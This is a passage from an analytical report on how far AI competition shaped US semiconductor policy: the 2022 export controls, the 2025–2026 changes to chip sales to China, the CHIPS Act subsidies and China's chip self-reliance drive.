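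Only the last of these counts against the industry hypothesis. Officials who wanted to hold back all of Chinese industry might still have stopped where they did because they feared retaliation or because American carmakers were short of chips. Estevez said that General Motors should not have to park unfinished cars while it waited for an airbag chip. The gap also counts a little against weapons as the main concern, because weapons use many older chips. Sullivan had said in the September speech that Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into its military equipment.

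Taken alone, the tool and memory limits fit a wish to hold back Chinese chipmaking at least as well as a wish to hold back Chinese AI. The rules would also have hurt Chinese AI more if they had banned sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast DRAM that AI chips depend on, but BIS did not restrict it until about two years later.

### Who wanted the rules

Ben Buchanan, who became a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, described the policy's origins in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He said a small group of staff arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. Research published in 2020 had found that AI models improve predictably when trained with more computing power, a pattern known as scaling laws, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, seemed to confirm it. The group spent 2021 and 2022 getting the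 controls through the government, while few senior people cared about AI.

Buchanan also said that officials had publicly justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Buchanan insisted that this justification was entirely true and that the policy made sense even without believing in AI as capable as people. If this account is right, AI influenced the people who designed the controls more than the public reasons suggested.

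Buchanan's account depends on memory, as memoirs do, but publications from 2020 support part of it. Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the United States should stop worrying about data and concentrate on computing power. Saif Khan, another member of the group, was the lead author of a 2020 CSET study that called hardware the natural target for controls on AI. Both had published the idea before they joined the White House, and the rules put it into practice. The success of ChatGPT can't have influenced what they wrote in 2020. These publications would be very surprising if the people who drafted the processor limits had been mainly concerned with weapons or industry, though they are weaker evidence about the superiors who approved the limits.

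Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, described more mixed opinions in a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. Some colleagues were certain that AI would keep improving with computing power, while others, perhaps including McGuire, thought this was a strong possibility. All of them expected the controls to be worthwhile either way. McGuire also said that the method came from the 2020 measure against Huawei, in which the Trump administration denied the company almost all advanced chips. The Biden administration extended the method to all of China, but only for certain kinds of chip.

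Sullivan may have taken AI more seriously than the September speech suggests. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, he organised a classified exercise in the White House Situation Room in 2022 to explore how an AI arms race with China might unfold. If the exercise took place before October, it would be good evidence that AI worried the most senior officials when they approved the rules, but if it took place in December, it might have been a response to ChatGPT. Without the month, it adds only weak evidence that AI drove the controls.

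### Why October 2022?

The rules predate ChatGPT, but US officials were already concerned about AI. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included AI in a list of emerging technologies that it might control, and in the summer of 2022 it told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. Those orders became public on 1 September. BIS's press release for the October rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described such chips as essential for highly capable AI. The first processors that BIS restricted across the whole of China in this period were therefore AI chips. By July, though, it had told American toolmakers that they needed licences to supply Chinese factories making chips of 14 nanometres or finer, so the order of these steps doesn't show that AI came first.

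None of this explains why the controls came in October. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked why the administration acted then instead of waiting for its allies. Estevez answered that "the timing just worked out". BIS had announced a review of its China policy in July, the rules were complicated, and officials published them when they were ready, although the Netherlands and Japan had not yet agreed to matching controls. This explanation is more believable because it is dull, since an official looking for credit could easily have claimed to be responding to a new threat.

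AI probably affected the year of the controls more than the month. If large language models had arrived three years later, with GPT-3 in 2023, Buchanan's group would have come to the White House without its best evidence and would have found it much harder to persuade Sullivan to cut Nvidia off from such a large market. Officials would still have had to deal with SMIC, the supercomputing centres and military-civil fusion. They would probably have tightened controls on chipmaking tools and particular companies, but a ban on processors for all of China would have come later, if at all.

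### The verdict

The United States would probably have placed new limits on China's access to advanced chips even without AI. Officials had been adding such limits several times a year, both parties supported them, and worries about either weapons or Chinese industry would have been reason enough for more. It is less clear that the United States would have banned selling fast processors to anyone in China. That ban had a precedent in the computer export limits of the 1990s, but the United States had relaxed those for years and might well not have returned to them without AI.

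AI probably brought the controls forward and made them much larger. The staff who pushed for them began in 2021 because of what they believed about AI, and the biggest change in the policy was extending controls from listed companies to a whole country. This conclusion about timing and scale is less certain than the next part of the verdict, because it depends heavily on the recollections of people who are proud of the result.

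AI almost certainly shaped the processor limits. It was one of several reasons for the limits on tools for making logic chips and DRAM, and probably a minor reason for the limits on tools for making flash memory. The supercomputer limit mostly continued a policy from 2015.

Allen was therefore right about what was new in the rules, but "strangling" Chinese AI does not account for all of them. The internal drafts would be the best test. If the earliest versions from 2021 dealt with tools and supercomputers and the processor limits came later, that would support this verdict. If the processor limits came first and officials added the tool controls to stop China from making its own processors, there would be a much stronger case that the rules would not have existed in October 2022 without AI.

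## Why have the US chip rules been loosened and tightened since 2025?

The October 2022 rules barred Chinese buyers from the fastest AI chips. Since January 2025 the US government has blocked more sales, allowed them again, approved a much stronger chip, and then added restrictions elsewhere. These reversals help show how far AI competition drives policy. If the government's overriding aim were to stay ahead of China in AI, we would expect it to refuse China the chips that AI needs. The sales therefore need another explanation, or an account of how they help the US stay ahead.

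| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The government stops Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the January rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15% of their revenue from such sales | Looser, at a price |
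| December 2025 | Trump offers China the stronger H200 for a 25% share | Looser, at a price |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS starts to judge H200 sales to China case by case | Looser |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS states that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences | Tighter, or no change |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS restricts overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for destinations that BIS considered safe. It also covered the weights of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained. Exporters had until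 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. The older limits on sales to China stayed in force, so this was hardly a concession to China.

The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit under the American limits on sales to China, is a better test. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the US government halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision about three months later.

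Allowing sales of the H200 was a larger step. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000. That limit is more than four times the score of 4,800 at which BIS began refusing sales in 2022. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not go short and that China would receive no more than half as many of the chips as the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips. This brought chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where the government could charge a 25% tariff that Trump had ordered the day before the rule was published.

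### Can AI competition explain selling to a rival?

BIS described the January 2026 loosening as necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Officials had earlier given much the same reason for refusing the sales, so it does not help identify the motive.

There is a serious argument, however, that selling chips to China helps the US compete in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the administration wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. A company that builds its AI on Nvidia's chips and software has less reason to buy from Huawei, and Chinese chipmakers then lose the customers they need in order to improve. Trump also signed an order that month promoting exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning chips, models and software sold together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump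 Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) counted the order among the administration's achievements in AI.

An AI explanation that fits both refusing to sell chips and selling them has to be tested on how the government sold them. Buyers become dependent on a supplier who is cheap and reliable. The three-month halt showed Chinese companies that supplies of the H20 could end overnight, and a 25% charge makes American chips more expensive. But an allowance of half the American volume is generous, and selling chips a generation behind the best would suit a government that wanted customers but not equals. I would expect a policy designed to create dependence to include the allowance and the older chips, but not the halt or the charge.

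China's government was reluctant to depend on American chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026; see also Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August China approved deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, by which time Chinese chips had taken much of the market (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By 18 November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether, although it had American approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Beijing evidently took the dependence argument seriously, but this doesn't show whether that argument persuaded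 Washington.

### Trade, lobbying and money

Trade bargaining explains the timing better. In July 2025 Lutnick said that the government had allowed H20 sales as part of a deal in which China resumed shipping rare-earth magnets. That September BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, and in November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a truce with China. Security officials would have had no reason of their own to suspend it after six weeks.

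Trump supplied further evidence in November 2026, when he was asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict one of Nvidia's customers. He suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reported. The remark is more believable because it is an awkward thing for a president to say about a security measure.

Lobbying also mattered. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, met Trump at the White House a few days before the H20 reversal. In March 2026 the Commerce Department proposed a new tiered licensing system and withdrew it a little over a week later after the AI industry objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. But Nvidia had also lobbied the Biden administration, with much less success, so lobbying can't explain the change by itself. Trump, unlike Biden,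 treated chip sales as something to trade.

Revenue is the weakest of these explanations for the H20. The government allowed the sales in July and agreed on its 15% share in August, so the share can't have been the reason for the decision unless officials were already planning it. Revenue may have mattered more for the H200, because Trump announced the sale and the government's 25% share together. But so few of those chips reached China that the government can have earned little from them. Still, officials wanted the sales to happen. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster.

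### A clarification in May

The guidance of 31 May 2026 may not have changed the law. Since November 2023 the regulations had required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was. The January 2025 rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters wondered whether the requirement still applied, and Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia kept acquiring chips.

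Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington on 29 May. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS responded that the license requirement had applied all along. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the rule it had stopped enforcing. Some officials privately disagreed. Whether or not BIS was right, the memo explains why it issued a notice about a drafting problem that weekend, and no advance in AI is needed to explain the timing. However, nobody would have circulated the memo if the chips had not mattered for AI.

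### The rule of November 2026

Under the guidance, Chinese companies could still rent the use of chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data centre.

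The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in or owned from China, Macau or any other place under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" at a combined processing score of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's figures, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a small number for a company that trains large models. Sellers also need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent. BIS tightened its checks on chips from foreign factories and formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule.

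The phrase "super intelligence" in the press release is not evidence of motive, because Trump had signed an order on 29 September directing agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). Some agencies still write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the phrase shows at most that BIS followed the order.

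Three explanations compete for the rule:

- AI competition: officials acted because Chinese companies were training advanced models on rented American chips.
- Scandal and Congress: officials acted because they needed an answer to critics who said they had let China get hold of Nvidia's chips.
- Maintenance: officials acted because the gap weakened existing controls, and would have closed it whatever the chips were for.

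The scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. (NPR reported that the board reinstated him on 23 November.) Alice Huang reportedly helped to arrange $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. BIS issued its rule the following Monday, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal.

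### What officials had planned before the scandal

If the scandal produced the rule, drafting should have begun after the scandal did. The dates are against this.

| Part of the rule | Earliest dated sign | Before 12 November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests based on where a company's parent is | Requirement of November 2023 | Yes |
| Repeal of the January 2025 rule | Announcement of May 2025 | Yes |
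| Limits on remote access | Bill introduced in Congress in 2025; draft rule reported in August 2026 | Yes |
| Licences for Malaysia | Draft reported by Bloomberg in July 2025 | Yes |
| Restrictions involving Thailand and Singapore | Thailand in the same Bloomberg report; both in August 2026 | Yes |
| Licences for Indonesia and Brazil | The published rule | Unclear |
| New checks on foreign chip factories | The published rule | Unclear |

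The August evidence comes from The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. Tom's Hardware summarised it on 28 August and added that the Commerce Department might show the rule to trade groups in September. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales already required exporters to list any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely, and buyers to screen their remote customers. So some officials were worried about rented chips ten months before the resignation, while the US was loosening its chip rules.

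The scandal therefore fails the hoop test as the origin of the rule's main provisions. But Morrison Foerster judged that lawyers had generally anticipated some of the changes and not others, so the scandal may still have added provisions to a rule that was already coming. The provisions on Brazil, Indonesia and factory checks are the most likely additions, though the absence of an earlier leak about them is weak evidence that nobody had already drafted them.

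The resignation came too late to inspire the draft, but the investigation of Megaspeed could have been one of the reasons officials wanted a rule. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department that Tang reported. Megaspeed's business was exactly the kind that the rule restricts.

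### Three days or ninety?

The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November. The press release is dated 15 November, and BIS filed the rule for public inspection on the 16th. Two news reports got the effective date wrong. Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said it would take effect in 90 days.

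The 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to the companies concerned. These data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day period.

Neither the speed of the rule nor the way BIS issued it is a sign of panic. The rule took effect within three days, and BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Johnson noted that agencies often reserve this route for emergencies, but BIS uses it routinely, including for the October 2022 controls and the January 2025 rule. Its loosening of H200 sales took effect on the day of publication, with no comment period.

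### Did the scandal set the date?

The closeness of the dates is better evidence that the scandal hurried the rule. On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. Suppose a rule at that stage had a 25% chance of appearing within a week if nobody was under pressure, and a 75% chance if the department badly wanted something to show. The rule appeared four days later, which would triple the odds that the scandal hurried it. An analyst who missed the report and thought the rule was equally likely to come in any of the 26 weeks after August would replace the 25% with 4% and multiply the odds by nearly twenty.

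Three is the more defensible number, but it may be too low. Criticism of the department began before the resignation, so the scandal could also be why the draft was nearly finished on 12 November.

Two other facts support the same conclusion. The rule came out on the day Trump left for his expected meeting with Xi. A government that put trade talks first would normally have held it back until he returned, so something outweighed the talks that week. The press release also said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd because agencies seldom disclaim their own rules. Bessent had just accused Lutnick's department of being slow, so the statement looks like part of that quarrel, though it doesn't show when the Treasury got involved.

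Congress had already been pressing for tighter controls. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He mentioned both loopholes that China had exploited "for years" and America's lead in the AI race, so his statement supports maintenance of existing controls and AI competition about equally as explanations for the rule.

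### Was it only maintenance?

BIS often closes gaps in its chip controls. Perkins Coie listed updates to the October 2022 controls in October 2023, April 2024, October 2024 and December 2024, and the January 2025 rule made a fifth in 27 months. That rate implies about four more by November 2026, but BIS issued no regulation in that time that tightened the limits on AI chips. A pause that long would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, though the true figure is higher because such rules come in bunches. Given how often BIS updated the controls before, a new rule in 2026 needs no special trigger. The trade truce is the most likely reason for the long pause before it.

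Maintenance is a less convincing reason for closing this gap. In 2009, BIS was restricting fast computers because of nuclear weapons and knew that foreigners could rent American computing power, but it left renting alone then and again in 2014. The gap may have seemed harmless because weapons laboratories may be unwilling to run secret simulations on someone else's machines. Companies that train commercial AI models have no such difficulty, so AI made the gap worth closing.

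The rule's contents are consistent with this. BIS wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from the countries concerned to "train advanced SI models". Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. Officials who only wanted to make the old controls consistent would have had no reason to care what Chinese customers did with the rented chips.

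### The verdict

The government probably loosened its chip rules in 2025 and 2026 mainly because of trade bargaining, helped by Nvidia's lobbying, rather than because of AI competition. The argument that sales would keep China dependent on American technology gave officials a respectable reason for something they had other grounds to do. The trade talks also explain the timing. AI helps explain how the rules were loosened, because chips were worth bargaining over only while Chinese companies wanted them for AI, and because the limits on the chips' speed and quantity were meant to keep American companies ahead.

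The November 2026 rule is different because it probably would not exist without AI competition. If large language models had arrived three years late, November 2026 would have resembled November 2023, when BIS had just tightened its chip limits but still allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips abroad. BIS would most likely have kept allowing this.

AI had little to do with the month in which the rule came out. The trade truce seems to have delayed the rule, and the scandal seems to have hurried it. I think there is at most a one-in-three chance that it would have come out in the same week without the scandal. AI shaped the threshold and the focus on training models. Smuggling had more influence than AI on the choice of the five countries, and Megaspeed may also have influenced it.

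A dated draft would settle most of this. The White House office that reviews significant regulations publishes the date it receives each one, so an entry from September or October would mean the rule was already being prepared before the scandal broke. If the Commerce Department did show a text to trade groups in September, comparing it with the published rule would show what the scandal added. The Treasury's files matter more for finding out who pushed for the rule. If its officials took over the draft only in November, the scandal did more than hurry a rule that BIS was about to issue, and the estimate of one in three is too high.

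## Would governments have subsidised chip factories without AI?

While the United States was restricting China's access to chips, it also subsidised chip production at home under the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The subsidies are easier to judge than the controls because Congress debated them publicly for two years and several other governments introduced similar ones at about the same time.

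### What the law paid for

The U.S. Congress' *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), the first half of the law, provided $52.7 billion, with $39 billion for building, expanding and equipping factories, $11 billion for research, $2 billion for military chips, and $0.7 billion for training and projects abroad. Congress reserved $2 billion of the factory money for "mature" chips, older kinds used in cars and weapons. It also created an uncapped 25% tax credit for companies that started building chip factories by the end of 2026. Senators estimated that the subsidies and the credit would together cost $76 billion.

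The law began as two bills. *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill Will Help Bring Production of Semiconductors* (2020), from Senator Warner's office, announced the first on 10 June 2020 and listed the bill's aims as a secure supply chain, jobs and national security. Sixteen days later, a group including the conservative Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, introduced a rival, the American Foundries Act (*Cotton Bill to Support Semiconductor Manufacturing in U.S* (2020), from Senator Cotton's office). Each bill would have spent between $20 billion and $25 billion. Congress wrote a factory programme into the annual defence law of 1 January 2021 but did not fund it for another nineteen months.

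By June 2021, when the Senate first voted for the money, the sum had doubled to $52 billion, and it hardly changed after that. The increase therefore came between the summers of 2020 and 2021, the year carmakers ran out of chips.

### Where AI appears

The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the half of the law that pays for factories. Congress listed seven aims for the factory money: a resilient supply chain, secure chips for national security, leadership in chip technology, economic growth and jobs, a skilled workforce, the inclusion of poorer people and small businesses, and chips for important manufacturing industries.

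AI is prominent in the Act's other half, which deals with research. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Chips and Science Act* lists it first among ten technologies for federal research agencies to invest in. One section of the Act, now in the U.S. Code (2022), directs the national standards institute to support research on measuring chips designed for AI. AGORA's *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act* covers the research half separately because AGORA, a database of AI laws, separates AI provisions from laws that also deal with other matters.

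The Senate's final debate followed the same division. The Congressional Record (2022) prints in full the speeches on the bill before the vote of 27 July 2022. Senators mentioned AI seven times, when discussing research money, scholarships or China's ambitions, and never when discussing what the new factories would make. Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who wrote the research half with Schumer, warned that China planned on "winning the AI race". When he discussed the factories, he talked about smartphones, cars, household appliances and military equipment.

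Politicians can find it convenient not to mention AI, but the senators had no reason to hide a motive they were advertising elsewhere in the same bill. If AI had been the main reason for the factories, there might be a one-in-five chance that neither the text nor the speeches would mention it. If it was a minor reason or none, the chance might be four in five. On those guesses, the lack of any mention cuts the odds that AI was the main reason to a quarter of what they were.

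Some evidence suggests that AI did matter. In 2020, the AI commission that Congress had set up advised spending more on chips, partly to stay ahead in AI hardware, and its final report in March 2021 called for advanced factories on American soil. The vote was also close. The bill needed 60 votes to get past a budget objection and received 64, so it would have failed if five supporters had voted for it only because of AI. That is unlikely, because senators worried about China were also concerned about Huawei, hypersonic missiles and quantum computing. Two of the three absent senators would probably have voted for the bill too, since they were Democrats and their party supported it almost unanimously.

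John Cornyn, who introduced the first 2020 bill with Mark Warner, has described its origins more than once. In *CHIPS for America Act* (Cornyn, 2022), he told the Senate that he had known little about semiconductors at first and had learned that America needed to bring their production home from Asia. In a later statement from his office, he spoke of chips that train AI, on which weapons and industry would come to depend. But he also recalled that Mike Pompeo and Wilbur Ross, members of Trump's first cabinet, had warned about chips before the pandemic. AI seems to have become more important in his account after the law had passed.

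### Lost factories, Taiwan and the shortage

The United States had about 37% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Turning the Tide for Semiconductor Manufacturing in the U.S.* (2020) blamed much of the decline on subsidies that other countries had offered for years. The consultants' study it summarised estimated that building a factory and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government support. The association's members stood to receive US subsidies, but nobody seriously disputed that the cost gap existed, and it would have existed even if AI had stalled in 2016.

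Even Bernie Sanders, who voted against the bill as a gift to profitable companies, said that he fully supported expanding American chip production. He said the industry had closed more than 780 American plants and other sites and cut 150,000 jobs in twenty years.

Dependence on Taiwan was the main worry about security. In 2019 the island had about 92% of the world's capacity for making logic chips finer than 10 nanometres, and the United States had practically none. A Chinese blockade would have cut off the processors in phones, computers and data centres, with or without large AI models. (Some Taiwanese call this dependence a "silicon shield", because it gives other countries a reason to defend the island.)

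The chip shortage then gave senators from car-making states a reason to vote for chip factories that didn't depend on AI. Maria Cantwell, who managed the bill in the Senate, said the shortage cost the American economy $240 billion in 2021 and blamed it for a rise of more than 40% in used-car prices. Young told the Senate that General Motors had already idled its plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, twice that year.

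The shortage explains the timing of the law better than how the money was divided. Carmakers were short of older chips, but the law reserved only $2 billion for those, about 5% of the $39 billion for factories. In September 2022 the Commerce Department planned to spend about $28 billion on the most advanced chips. The fear of losing Taiwan explains that choice. AI could explain it too, but if AI had been driving the division of the money, the share for advanced chips should have risen after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In February 2024 the department's figure was still about $28 billion.

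### Half a century of chip subsidies

Governments subsidised chip industries long before any had an AI policy. In 1976 Japan's trade ministry brought five rival electronics companies into a joint research programme and paid about two-fifths of the cost. Within a decade Japanese companies dominated the memory chip market.

The United States responded in 1987 with Sematech, a consortium that received about $100 million a year from the Pentagon and about the same from its fourteen American member companies. In the same year, Taiwan's government put up nearly half the starting capital of TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker. South Korea shared the cost of memory research with its biggest companies and steered cheap credit to them. Sutter, Sargent and Singh (2023) noted in *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act*, written for the US Congress, that Taiwan also covers 50% of land costs and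 45% of construction costs for chip factories.

A new chip subsidy in Taiwan or South Korea therefore needs no special explanation. The United States has subsidised chipmakers less consistently. Its contributions to Sematech ended in 1996, and it offered nothing comparable for the next quarter of a century. But conditions in 2020 closely resembled those of 1987. In both years, American companies had lost ground to state-supported Asian rivals, and the Pentagon feared depending on foreign chips.

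The size of the subsidies is harder to explain from history. The 2022 law set aside $7.8 billion a year for factories, roughly thirty times what the Pentagon gave Sematech each year, adjusted for inflation. Much of the difference arises because Sematech did research, whereas the 2022 law helps pay for factories, and a single advanced one now costs more than $10 billion.

### Governments with less at stake in AI

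The comparison of states that compete over AI with states that don't, which was hardly possible for the chip controls, works fairly well here.

| Government | When | Public money | An early use of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Authorised January 2021, funded August 2022 | $52.7 billion, plus a tax credit | Mostly the most advanced chips |
| South Korea | May 2021 | Tax breaks with no fixed total | Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories |
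| Japan | December 2021 | ¥774 billion (nearly $7 billion) | Chips of 12 to 28 nanometres for cameras and cars |
| India | December 2021 | About $10 billion | Chips of 28 nanometres and older |
| European Union | Proposed February 2022, in force September 2023 | €43 billion, including private money | Chips of 12 to 28 nanometres for cars and industry |

In 2021 no company in India or Japan was close to the front of AI research, and Europe had little besides DeepMind, which was in London and so outside the EU. India, Japan and the EU still adopted chip subsidies within about a year of one another. The timing suggests a common cause, most obviously the chip shortage, which stopped car plants in Japan and Germany as well as in Indiana.

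The size of the subsidies doesn't match each country's stake in AI either. India offered about 0.3% of a year's national income. The American law came to about 0.2%, or 0.3% with the tax credit, though the United States had most of the world's leading AI laboratories. If AI had added much to the American effort, the United States would probably have offered a far larger share of its income than India did.

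But governments copy one another, which weakens the comparison. Sutter and her co-authors reported that several governments, particularly in East Asia, announced new support partly in response to the American law. India, Japan and the EU all acted after the Senate's vote of June 2021, when they could already expect an American subsidy. If AI had driven that subsidy and the others were only responding to it, the comparison would understate AI's influence.

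The factories those governments subsidised suggest that the distortion was small. TSMC's plants in Kumamoto in Japan and Dresden in Germany make similar chips, mainly for local manufacturers of cars, cameras and industrial equipment. Germany also promised Intel nearly €10 billion for a far more advanced plant, but Intel abandoned it in 2025. The United States was also imitating Asia, since the American industry's strongest argument in 2020 was that Asian governments had been paying for factories for decades. The policies being copied go back to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s.

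AI became a larger part of these programmes later. In November 2024 Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI together by 2030, many times its 2021 budget. Japan had a modest stake in AI in 2021, but its government evidently came to see a larger one, so the same comparison would be much less useful for subsidies adopted after 2023.

### Did American controls create China's drive for self-reliance?

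China began its drive to build its own chip industry before its national AI plan and at least seven years before the export controls of October 2022. The controls therefore can't explain why the drive exists, although people who think they backfired sometimes say they caused it. By 2013 China was spending more on imported chips than on imported crude oil. In June 2014 its State Council issued a guideline for developing the chip industry, and a national investment fund for it followed in September. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan of May 2015, called for the country to produce 70% of its core components and materials by 2025.

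American policy was partly a reaction to this drive. According to Sutter and colleagues, Chinese purchases of foreign chip companies starting in 2014 prompted the United States and its allies to protect and promote their own. A council of scientific advisers reported to President Obama on the threat in January 2017, six months before China published its AI plan.

The controls may still have made the drive faster or larger. China has filled its national fund three times.

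| Round | Size | American measures in the years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | None against the industry as a whole |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Bans on sales to the telecoms company ZTE, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua and Huawei |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | The controls of 2022 and later additions |

The three rounds of China's chip fund came about five years apart, so American controls don't seem to have hurried the third. If the fund had grown by the same percentage from 2019 to 2024 as it did from 2014 to 2019, the third round would have been about 300 billion yuan, 13% less than it actually was. If it had grown by the same amount, the third round would have been 22% smaller. But American bans had probably already enlarged the second round, so these comparisons may understate their effect. The first round was 60% smaller than the third, but American pressure can't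 account for that whole difference, because China's economy and chip industry had also grown.

Figures for China's total support are even less certain. Sutter and colleagues estimated it at $322 billion by 2023, including a $143 billion package that Reuters reported in December 2022, two months after the controls, as a response to American pressure. In January 2023 Bloomberg reported that China had paused large-scale chip spending because of the cost of the pandemic. The package may never have been carried out in that form, so the $322 billion is an unreliable measure of money spent, and the package's timing is weak evidence that the controls spurred spending.

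The controls probably had their greatest effect on the form of the drive. Before 2022 Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines, and companies such as Tencent preferred Nvidia's processors to Huawei's. The controls turned these reluctant customers into buyers of Chinese tools and AI chips, which would have been harder for a state fund to do. AI was a main reason for the limits on processors, so it influenced China's chip industry through American policy as well as through China's own wish to lead in AI.

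### Intel and the AI boom

The subsidies have changed since Trump returned to office. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel, the only American company that makes advanced logic chips for itself and others, in exchange for roughly $11 billion in subsidies. Intel said the agreement would accelerate American "technology and manufacturing leadership". But Intel was losing money and had largely missed the market for AI chips, so the government looks more like it was rescuing a national champion than trying to win at AI. Two weeks earlier Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign over business ties to China, which helps explain the timing.

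The idea of taking shares in return for subsidies is also older than the AI boom. In July 2022 Sanders proposed that companies receiving subsidies give the government warrants or shares, but the Senate did not take up his amendment. Young, whose research bill became the core of the Act, later objected that Congress had never meant the government to own a large part of Intel (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*).

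Nazzaro reported that the Commerce Department was doing the same on a smaller scale in July 2026, offering seven companies $874 million in exchange for minority stakes. Up to $300 million was for GlobalFoundries, which in 2018 gave up competing to make the most advanced processors. Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke of domestic capabilities, well-paid jobs and keeping America at the forefront of the chip industry. By 2026 AI would have been the convenient reason to give, so the older aims he named were probably real. Yu (2026) reported in *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run* that support for Intel was still growing that October.

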